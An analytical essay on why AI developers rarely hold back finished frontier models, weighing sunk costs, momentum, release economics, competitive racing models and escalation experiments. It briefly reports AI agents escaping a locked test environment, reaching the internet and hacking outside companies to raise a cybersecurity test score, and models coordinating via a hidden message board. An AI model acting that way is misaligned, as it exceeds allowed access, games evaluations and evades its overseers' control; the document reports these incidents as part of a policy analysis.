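# Sunk Costs and Organizational Momentum After AI Training: Who Can Still Stop a Finished Model

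## The claim, and what can still be decided after training

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend months and hundreds of millions of dollars training each of their largest AI models. When the main training ends, the company has a finished model, which is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system responds to users. The company must then decide whether to release the model, restrict it to certain customers, delay it, rework it or abandon it.

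The decision matters to people outside the company because some recent models can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks. Several developers have published a safety framework, a policy that says which abilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards (trained refusals, filters, monitoring, restricted access). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the frameworks also set conditions for halting development and release, so on paper a company can stop.

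The claim is that, in practice, a finished model mostly can't be stopped. The strongest version is that the company still has every technical means of holding the model back but has lost the ability to use them. The money has been spent, and people want something to show for it. Rivals will launch within weeks. Staff, customers and investors have planned around a release date, and whoever has the authority to stop the release works for the same company as everyone who wants it to go ahead. The staff run the tests and write the reports, and the model ships anyway.

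Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article, comes close to this. It argues that a company that slows down falls behind rivals that keep going, so the strain on its promises rises with the money at stake. It blames the arrangement rather than the people, since companies write their own rules and then judge their own compliance. Its main source is Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework. He said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky was in a position to know, though he was also explaining why Anthropic had dropped a binding commitment. The pressure he describes came from what the rule would have forced the company to do next if a test came back positive, not really from money already spent.

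Rivals add pressure too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), describes a loop in which one competitor accepts more risk, others have reason to match it, and the first then has reason to go further, until everyone has either raised their tolerance for risk or left the race. Governments can push the same way. In September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

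### Other explanations

One can agree that companies rarely stop and still reject this account of why.

The real obstacles may be technical. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that developers start producing them, but acknowledged that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety" of more dangerous future systems. Eighteen months later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still found the methods immature in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, a company that ships a dangerous one may not have known it was dangerous.

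Release may instead be good business, with no bias involved. Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, argued in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that a developer earns back much of its training cost in the few months after launch, before rivals catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay costs money. This release window would be the same for a company that had got its model for free. Sunk costs are also irrelevant in a less flattering version from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which notes that firms in many industries have knowingly kept selling harmful products because the profits outweighed the costs.

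The premise may also be wrong, and companies may in fact stop finished models. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) collects reasons why organizations abandon AI systems, including changed priorities, as when the payments company Klarna backed away from its "AI-first" policy. That is quite different from a developer shelving a finished model worth hundreds of millions. A closer case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model named Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* called it possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Because so many models had been released before it, the pause is weaker evidence that companies stop than it would otherwise be.

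These explanations overlap, and one launch can have several causes, but they lead to different predictions. If momentum drives releases, stopping should get harder as the launch date approaches, even when the evidence of danger and the expected revenue stay the same. If business sense drives them, decisions should follow expected revenue and liability, whatever the company has already spent. If ignorance drives them, better tests should change decisions. Telling these explanations apart in a given case requires knowing what the company had spent, what it could technically still do, who could say no, what pressures favored release and what the company decided.

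### From training run to release

The path to a released model goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers run experiments at small scale, generate artificial training data and try out ideas, to settle what the big run should look like.
2. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and other data. Software adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next.
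3. In post-training, the developer turns this raw predictor into something useful, showing it good answers and training it to refuse certain requests. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which, as the trade blog SmarterX explains, a model picks up advanced skills by trial, error and feedback.
4. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, test the model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with the company's thresholds.
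5. Employees start using the model inside the company. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the most advanced systems often see internal use first.
6. The company releases the model, either by running it on its own servers and selling access or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

The steps don't strictly happen in this order. Testing begins during training, and a company can send a model back to step 3 at any time, so "finished" means only that the main training is over.

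Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. It multiplied about 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip by a rental price of around $2 an hour. Epoch got the same figure by adding the wear on purchased chips to the cost of electricity. But this is weak confirmation, because both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, and xAI's public statements on that are vague.

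*The price of the frontier*, by the writer Dror Poleg, charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, which cover only some models. The most expensive run in the data cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, and one year of that growth from Grok 4's cost would bring the total to about $1.7 billion. The public evidence supports only a rough estimate of several hundred million dollars, and quite possibly more than a billion for the newest models.

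The final run is also a small part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which the final runs for released models took 9.6%. At two much smaller Chinese companies, the share was 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu warn that three companies and wide error bars don't support much of a theory, but even as a rough proportion, this means that someone who counts only the final run will understate the spending behind a finished model several times over. However, much of that spending bought knowledge the company can use in its next model, and the chips are still there, so withholding one model wastes less than the total.

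The recurring bills are even larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Spending on that scale can make the cost of a single past run look almost minor, but not the need for revenue from the next model.

### Sunk cost, escalation and momentum

A sunk cost is money or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is going badly. Organizational momentum is pressure to continue a project that comes from the plans, launch dates, careers, contracts and promises people have built around it.

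Suppose a company has spent $400 million training a model and plans to launch it in three weeks. A late test finds evidence that the model will help strangers break into hospital networks. Fixing this would take two months and cost $30 million.

The $400 million is the sunk cost. It is gone whether the company launches, repairs or deletes the model, so it gives no reason to prefer any of these. An executive who says "we can't throw away $400 million" is committing the sunk-cost fallacy. If the company reads the test result, launches on the date anyway and orders more chips to serve the model, it has escalated, whatever the cause. The momentum is whatever would push toward launch even if nobody mentioned the $400 million: sales staff have signed contracts with the date in them, a partner has announced a product that depends on the model, and the head of the project has told the board it will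 ship. This momentum would be just as strong if training had cost only $4 million.

Some sources of momentum are good reasons to continue. A penalty for breaking a contract is a future cost, so a sensible manager counts it. If the company launches because it expects to earn $600 million in four months and to lose most of that by waiting two months, the forecast alone explains the launch, whether or not the launch is ethical.

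*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of whether language models escalate as people do, traces the idea to the organizational psychologist Barry Staw, who found that people responsible for a failing investment tend to persist with it. Researchers have since offered several explanations, including the money already spent, the sense that a project is nearly complete, and personal accountability for the original choice. At the end of a training run, all of these favor continuing. According to one study cited in *To Build or Not to Build?*, an AI project needs both an "internal champion" and an "executive sponsor" to succeed. By the end of training, someone senior has probably been vouching for the model for a year or more. How far the laboratory evidence on escalation applies to large companies is a separate question.

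### A late point with much still open

The classic statement of the general problem is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what it will do. Later they can see its effects, but by then, Collingridge wrote, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). He did not think the dilemma hopeless, and wanted controls that could adapt as evidence came in. *The Moral Check* (2026) applies his dilemma to advanced AI, where the time between a breakthrough and a commercial product keeps shrinking, leaving less time to learn anything before the product takes hold.

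The end of training comes late for the company, which has already spent most of the money for this model, fixed the design choices and made launch plans. It comes early for everyone else, because no customer depends on the model yet and no copies are in circulation. The company also knows far more than it did at the start because it now has a model to test, although some effects will appear only when millions of people use it. If the claim about momentum is right, the stage of Collingridge's dilemma when a technology is hard to change begins inside the company before the public has seen the product.

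A developer with a finished model can still do any of the following.

- Withhold it. The weights stay on the company's servers, and it can change its mind later.
- Limit access. It can release the model in stages, admit only vetted users, or let people use the model without ever handing over the weights. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) found many company policies silent on how a model's risk category changes with the kind of access, and warned that the access that attracts the most paying customers may also help malicious users most.
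- Add safeguards. These cost something to run. OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its own models in 2026, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers, according to SmarterX.
- Retrain it. More post-training is comparatively cheap. Removing dangerous knowledge at the source is not, since that means filtering the data before pre-training and paying for a second run. Ziosi and colleagues report evidence that filtering can keep a model ignorant of complex scientific subjects but does much less about simpler tendencies such as toxic language.
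- Delete it. This gives up the model for good, though the company keeps its code, its data and whatever it learned.

Several of these options remain after release, as long as the model runs on the developer's own machines. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper, describes a set of such measures for models that turn out to be dangerous after launch. In 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers to comply with a demand from the US government, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

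### The technical limits

These options depend on how well the company knows its model, and tests miss things. Evaluators may fail to draw out an ability that the model has, and a safety case cannot rule out a risk that nobody thought of. Ziosi and colleagues worry that relying on a safety case could create a false sense of safety. Something like this happened at OpenAI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models there trained for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and the company noticed only after its models had hacked an outside firm. Of the evidence for the technical explanation, this is the most troublesome for the claim about momentum, because even a company under no pressure would have had to find the message board.

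A model can still be stolen if its developer withholds it. A witness told the Canadian parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that they knew from first-hand experience that the leading laboratories lack the resources to withstand a sustained campaign by a state to steal their systems. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the developer's later decisions will not affect that copy.

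A company can choose to cause the same effect by publishing the weights. The model then exists permanently and nobody can withdraw it, as Just Security points out, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 release. Unlike the other limits, this one arises only once a company has decided to release the model, so it makes that decision irreversible without making it harder to say no beforehand.

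A model also poses risks before release, because employees and automated systems use it inside the company. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paused the company's training in response. Outsiders know little about how companies approve internal use, and some researchers cited by Ziosi and colleagues suspect that companies may largely lack rules for it. A company that holds a model back from the public can therefore still run much of the risk and get much of the benefit. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI said it had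 reached its goal of an "automated research intern," a system that helps build its successors and is useful even without customers.

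## Why releasing can pay even though the training money is gone

The company with the $400 million model and the worrying late test may still launch on time even if nobody there makes a mistake about sunk costs. A short calculation shows when this can happen.

### The release inequality

Let *m* be the model's monthly margin (revenue minus running costs) while it is ahead of its rivals, and let *d* be the number of months a fix would take. Let *L* be the total loss to everybody if the model causes the feared harm. The probability of that harm is *p*₀ if the company launches today and *p*₁ if it fixes the model first. The company bears only a share *s* of the loss, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

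Launching today earns *m* × *d* that the company would otherwise give up, and it raises the company's expected loss by (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* × *s*. A company that cares only about money therefore ships now if

*m* × *d* > (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* × *s*

The training cost is the same either way, so it cancels.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would earn a margin of $150 million a month, a fix would take two months, and the fix would lower the probability of a $100 billion harm by one percentage point. Delay then costs the company $300 million, and the fix prevents $1 billion of expected harm. A company that bears 10% of the loss compares $300 million with $100 million and ships now. A company that bears 40% compares $300 million with $400 million and waits. Both have the same model, test result and training bill, and an outsider who saw only the first company's launch could easily mistake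 it for a sunk-cost error.

The break-even share in this example is 30%. It moves a good deal when the assumptions do:

| Assumption changed | Cost of waiting | Share of the loss above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | 30% |
| The repair itself costs $30 million | $330 million | 33% |
| The fix lowers the risk by 3 points instead of 1 | $300 million | 10% |
| The margin is $500 million a month | $1 billion | 100% |

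The third row suggests that better arithmetic won't settle these decisions. Nobody can currently tell a one-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe from a three-point reduction, yet a company bearing 20% of the loss should ship in the first case and wait in the second. Whoever supplies the estimate therefore largely makes the decision, and a biased manager can do the calculation correctly and still get the answer they wanted by choosing the estimate.

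The share *s* also has a ceiling, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion, based on its latest funding round. If a disaster caused $10 trillion in losses, even a judgment that wiped out the company would cover less than 10% of them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Liability does very little to deter a company from risking harm on that scale. The company could still hold back if the people running it care about strangers, which has the same effect in the formula as a higher *s*.

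### How quickly the window closes

Dean Ball, quoted by Willison, in effect argues that *m* is large and short-lived. In June 2026, after the US government had restricted Anthropic's new model Fable, Ball wrote of a "narrow window that labs have to make their accounting work." He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve a hundred approved companies.

The argument depends on whether the window of high margins closes on a fixed date. If rivals will catch up in November whatever the company does, launching in September instead of July loses two months of high margins for good. If the window instead lasted four months from any launch date, waiting would only postpone the money. Ball assumes something close to the first case, which seems right for a fast-moving industry. But it also means that an order delaying every developer equally would cost each of them much less than a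 delay by one company alone.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's measurements of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest soon after a model first reached the score, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology push the price down, which is roughly the window Ball describes.

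A price that falls 66% a quarter falls about 8% a week. If a model's margin shrank at the same rate and sales volume stayed level, a two-month delay would cost about half of the model's lifetime earnings. At the average rate of price decline, the delay would cost about a third.

Those are probably overestimates. The measured price is what customers pay, and the developer's running costs have been falling too. The economist Tabarrok (2026) uses the same figures in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* to argue that freely downloadable models threaten the leading companies less than people think, since the leaders' models also get cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Some of the decline also comes from companies undercutting their own earlier models. In Epoch AI's main example, an OpenAI model answered PhD-level science questions for 30 cents each in January 2025, and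 under 18 months later a different OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents each. Other estimates of the decline, collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

Customers also don't leave as soon as a better model appears. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. It argues that switching costs last longer, because business customers have built Anthropic's coding tool into their own systems. If margins faded as fast as benchmark leads, a two-month delay would cost between a tenth and a fifth of the model's lifetime earnings, which is a lot of money but not enough to threaten a company's survival.

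Rivals can reduce a model's profit margins, though, even if their own models are weaker. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a law firm's newsletter, lists OpenAI's model Sol at $5 per million tokens (small chunks of text) of input and $30 per million of output, against $10 and $50 for Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz had judged Sol weaker than Mythos, Fable's restricted sibling. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a home computer trail the best systems by a year or less, so developers can't charge high prices for a given level of ability for long.

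Ball is right that delaying a release costs money, but how much depends on the customers. A company selling mainly to individuals who can switch in a minute risks losing more from a week's delay than one whose product runs inside a bank.

### Do models earn back what they cost?

Public accounts can't confirm Ball's claim that much of the training cost is recovered during the window, because they cover whole companies rather than individual models. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a leaked audited statement showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Anthropic's finances look healthier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing as showing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*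 that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter, on revenue of $17 billion.

A company can lose money every year while each of its models makes a profit. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion after running costs. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the company spends $3.5 billion on the successor while earning that $2 billion, and reports a loss of $1.5 billion. The reverse is possible too, since the accounts don't break down revenue by model.

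Ball's claim is plausible for the cost of the final training run but doubtful for the cost of the whole research program. At the invented example's $150 million a month, a model would take a little over three months to earn back the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4. But OpenAI's final runs used only about a tenth of its research computing, and earning back ten times as much would take nearly three years.

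None of this changes the inequality, which depends only on future margin. This still matters because companies pay for the next model partly out of the last one's earnings, so a company that delays one launch may have to train the successor more slowly.

### When past spending is a good reason

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that the usual advice to ignore sunk costs entirely is too strict. They say people can rationally take past spending into account because of the information it carries, their reputation, and limits on their money and time. Some of these reasons apply much more strongly than others to a finished AI model.

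Information is the weakest of these reasons to release. The amount already spent can be a clue to how promising a project looked at the start, and *Mnemonomics* (2011) explains the sunk-cost habit in a similar way, as a workaround for imperfect memory. A manager who has forgotten why the company began a project may infer from its $400 million budget that somebody once had good reasons. But those reasons concerned what the model would earn, and the manager has to learn about hospital networks from the late test, not the budget.

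The amount spent on training can also indicate what it would cost to get the model again. Replacing the weights might cost another $400 million, which is a reason not to delete them, but not a reason against holding the model for two months.

Reputation can be a reason to release a model or to stop. A company that cancels finished products may find investors less willing to fund the next one and engineers less willing to spend a year on it. But staff can also leave because a company won't stop. When OpenAI paused some work on its models in 2026, Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

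Limited money is the most serious of the three. Suppose the company borrowed to pay for training, has $200 million in cash and must repay $400 million in three months. It will have $650 million by then if it launches now, but if it waits two months for the fix, it will have only $350 million and will default. Such a company might ship even if it bore 40% of the expected harm, a share at which the inequality favors waiting. The $400 million spent on training is still irrelevant, but the debt is a future payment, and the owners could lose everything if the company misses it. Two companies with identical models and risks can therefore rationally decide differently because one paid in cash and the other borrowed.

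This explanation would be strong for a poor company, but at least one leading developer isn't poor. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, enough to cover the third quarter's computing bill about thirteen times before counting any revenue. A company in that position can afford a two-month delay, so if it refuses one, the reason is something other than a lack of money.

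A company that has spent a year on one model can't start a different one and finish before its rivals, so it keeps the one it has. That is reasonable, and it favors repairing the model over scrapping it.

The writer Gwern takes a harder line in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, arguing that convincing cases of sunk-cost bias tend to involve organizations and are probably caused by something like competition rather than psychology. The experiments on individuals who have already invested, discussed in the next section, can't settle that question on their own.

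### Money already promised

Payments a company has agreed to make in future differ from money it has already spent. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or lease, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, and Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) reported them alongside the company's operating loss. Anthropic is betting that revenue will keep growing very fast. Its computing costs are already growing very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, less than a twentieth of its bill for the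 third quarter of 2026 alone.

If a company must pay for its chips whether or not it launches a model in three weeks, the payment is the same either way and drops out of the comparison, just as the training cost did. So for a single launch, having such bills doesn't quite mean the company has to release the model.

The promise still matters in two ways. It creates the cash problem just described, on a much larger scale, and it makes each extra sale more profitable because the company already has to pay for the computing. Suppose running the model takes $60 million of computing a month, which the original $150 million margin had subtracted. If the company owes that $60 million anyway and has no other use for the machines, the true margin from launching is $210 million a month, and a two-month delay costs $420 million. The company that bore 40% of the loss, which had chosen to wait, would now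 launch. But while chips are scarce, a company can use idle machines for research or its existing models, and most of this added profit disappears.

Promised payments therefore put pressure on companies to have some product that sells widely, which was Ball's point about data centers. They put less pressure on companies to launch a particular model on a particular day. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, describes investors' worry that falling prices will undermine the bet on AI. If these investors are right, companies will need to sell more to pay the same bills, and a model that only a few vetted customers can use will be harder to justify.

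### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before such a sale, Anthropic says it has applied to list on the Nasdaq.

A stock market listing makes it more expensive to delay a release. Morningstar cites reports of a target valuation of $2 trillion, about 31 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in July. If investors applied that multiple mechanically, a model bringing in $150 million a month would add roughly $56 billion to the company's value, and delaying its launch until after the share sale would lower the valuation at the sale by that much. Real investors would notice that the revenue was only late, but the people pricing the shares also look at recent growth, and Anthropic's had just slowed. In the same piece, a Morningstar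 analyst advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

Anthropic's legal form offers some protection from shareholder pressure to launch. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A special share gives its co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote to force a launch. They can still sell their shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the public-benefit duty could lead some investors to value the stock lower. A lower share price would reduce the value of the stock that employees and founders own.

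However, OpenAI announced its 2026 pause while it too was preparing for a listing, so market pressure evidently doesn't rule out stopping. Freedman expected that pressure to affect how long such pauses last.

### Rivals

Rivals matter in the inequality because they affect how quickly the margin disappears. They can also change how much risk a company will accept before it has anything to sell. The standard model of this second effect comes from "Racing to the Precipice," by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends it.

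Several firms race to build a transformative AI system. Each has a capability, which is how fast it could go with no precautions, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces a firm's speed by one unit, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the firms. At *e* = 0 a firm doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

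Now suppose every firm knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Call the leader's safety level *q*. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below *q* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *q* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*) × *q*. The runner-up therefore prefers to overtake whenever *e* × *q* is larger than Δ, so the highest safety level at which the leader can keep its lead is Δ ÷ *e*, capped at 1. With an enmity *e* of 0.5 and a lead Δ of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%, even though the firms in the model are rational and have no sunk costs.

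The model simplifies by assuming that the race happens once, that one winner takes the prize, and that every precaution slows a company down. Real companies sell competing products side by side, and a good safeguard sometimes helps sales. The model's result also depends heavily on the assumption that losing is nearly as bad as catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions such assumptions. It disputes the view that two rivals building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that this view overstates the prize, understates the risks that speed creates, and ignores that racing makes the opponent more likely to race as well. If so, racing isn't in the racer's own interest. Anthropic appears to accept the race as given. In Mowshowitz's reading of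 its filing, the company won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) simulated such a race with pairs of online volunteers, each playing a company. It builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which a developer that ignores safety moves faster but risks a personal setback. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

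Only winners were at risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing all earnings from the race, and a winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. In terms of the release inequality, players bore all of the possible loss in the game.

The analysis covered 338 players in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not affect their choices.

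The size of the prize may be part of the explanation. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn about 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against such an opponent wins the whole 100-point prize, with a 10% risk of losing it even in the most dangerous group, and can expect about 99 points. With a prize that large, a little corner-cutting raises a player's expected score at all three risk levels.

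The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. The clearest was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just done so. The finding in the paper's title is shakier. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step a player was ahead, so players who were behind took more risks. This was barely significant when the analysis controlled for players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

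The experiment supports the idea that people match a rival's risk-taking, but only weakly supports the idea that falling behind sets it off. Its players were individuals competing for a couple of pounds over about ten rounds, with no colleagues, regulators or victims. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that the harm was private, whereas a dangerous AI model mostly hurts other people. They also note that every player had a rival, and that only the level of risk changed between groups. The experiment didn't include a group racing toward a fixed target without rivals, which would have shown how much of the Unsafe play came from competition.

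## What experiments show about people who have already invested

Most of the evidence that people stick with a project after bad news comes from psychology experiments, and in most of those, students spent imaginary money. These experiments can show that the tendency exists, but they are much worse at showing how strong it is among executives deciding whether to launch a product.

### The failing division

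In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had about 240 business students play a financial executive at a company whose earnings were falling. The company had $10 million for extra research and development, all of which would go to either Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Five years later in the story, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion.

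Staw had some students choose which division would get the first $10 million, while others read that a different executive had chosen it. Within each group, some learned that the chosen division had recovered while the other division kept losing money, and the rest learned the reverse.

Students who had picked a division gave it about $13 million of the $20 million if it had failed and about $9 million if it had recovered. Students who had inherited the division gave it about $9 million if it had failed and about $8 million if it had recovered.

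The company had already spent the same $10 million in all four groups, so past spending alone can't explain the difference. Students invested the extra $4 million only when the result was bad and they were responsible for it. The usual explanation, given in *Vicarious entrapment*, a later paper on escalation, is that people want to see themselves positively, their own failures threaten that, and investing more lets them keep hoping to prove the first decision right. For the company with the $400 million model, this would mean that the training cost matters less than whether the person reading the late test result also approved the run.

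*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both increase escalation, but that escalation can also occur without them.

### Theatre tickets and a radar-proof plane

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether money already spent affects what people do. At Ohio University's theatre, the first 60 people to buy season tickets were randomly assigned to pay the normal price of $15 or to get a $2 or $7 discount. Arkes and Blumer dropped six people who had bought as couples, then collected the color-coded stubs after each play. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Nobody had to pay more to attend, so what they had paid months earlier shouldn't have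 mattered.

This famous result is rather fragile. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and price made no significant difference to attendance over the whole season. The comparisons for the first five plays reached significance only on a one-sided test, and the difference disappeared in the second half of the season. People who had saved $7 also went as often as people who had saved $2, which is odd if each extra dollar spent makes people more likely to attend.

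The effect was much larger in a story about an aircraft. Students imagined running an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane that radar can't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling one that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would still have spent the last 10% of the money. Other students read that the company had spent nothing and was considering putting $1 million into the same idea, against the same rival. Only 10 of 60 would have gone ahead.

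The aircraft scenario is the closest match in this research to a finished AI model, which can prompt both reluctance to waste money and a wish to finish something. But the $10 million project was also nearly done, so it's unclear from the answers which motive people acted on.

Arkes and Blumer also asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already invested put it at 41 out of 100, about a fifth higher than the 34 given by those who hadn't. This may be the finding that matters most for release decisions because, as the release inequality showed, whoever supplies the estimate of risk largely makes the decision. If a similar bias led managers to put the benefit of a safety fix a fifth too low, the break-even share in the earlier example would rise from 30% to about 38%. This would change the decision of a company whose share of the loss fell between those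 two figures, but not that of a company bearing 10%, which would ship in either case.

Personal involvement made a difference here too, though a smaller one. When students were only giving an opinion about "Acme Airlines", 37 of 58 (64%) favored finishing the plane, compared with 85% of students who imagined themselves as president. But only 2 of 37 would have had Acme start from scratch. Someone with no stake in a project can evidently still feel it should be finished.

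One of the paper's results weakens its conclusion. Students imagined that they had bought two ski trips for the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer told another group that they had won a free choice between the two trips, and 44 of 86 chose the $100 one. These students had spent nothing, so a sunk cost can't explain their answers. Perhaps some assumed that the more expensive trip was better.

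Arkes and Blumer explain the effect partly by a wish not to look wasteful. They also draw on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in millions of dollars. Managers who already feel $400 million down have 20 units of pain, and losing another $41 million would add only 1. Managers with no earlier loss would feel 6.4 units from the same $41 million. The first group is therefore more willing to gamble. Stopping also turns a possible loss into a certain one, and people give certain losses extra weight.

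### Failed and reversed results

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing these effects. Michał Białek and two colleagues (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) repeated Staw's task with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than in the original. Participants gave more to divisions that were doing well, and it made almost no difference who had made the first choice (*p* = 0.83). Only 11% took the easy option of splitting the money evenly, so boredom doesn't seem to explain the result.

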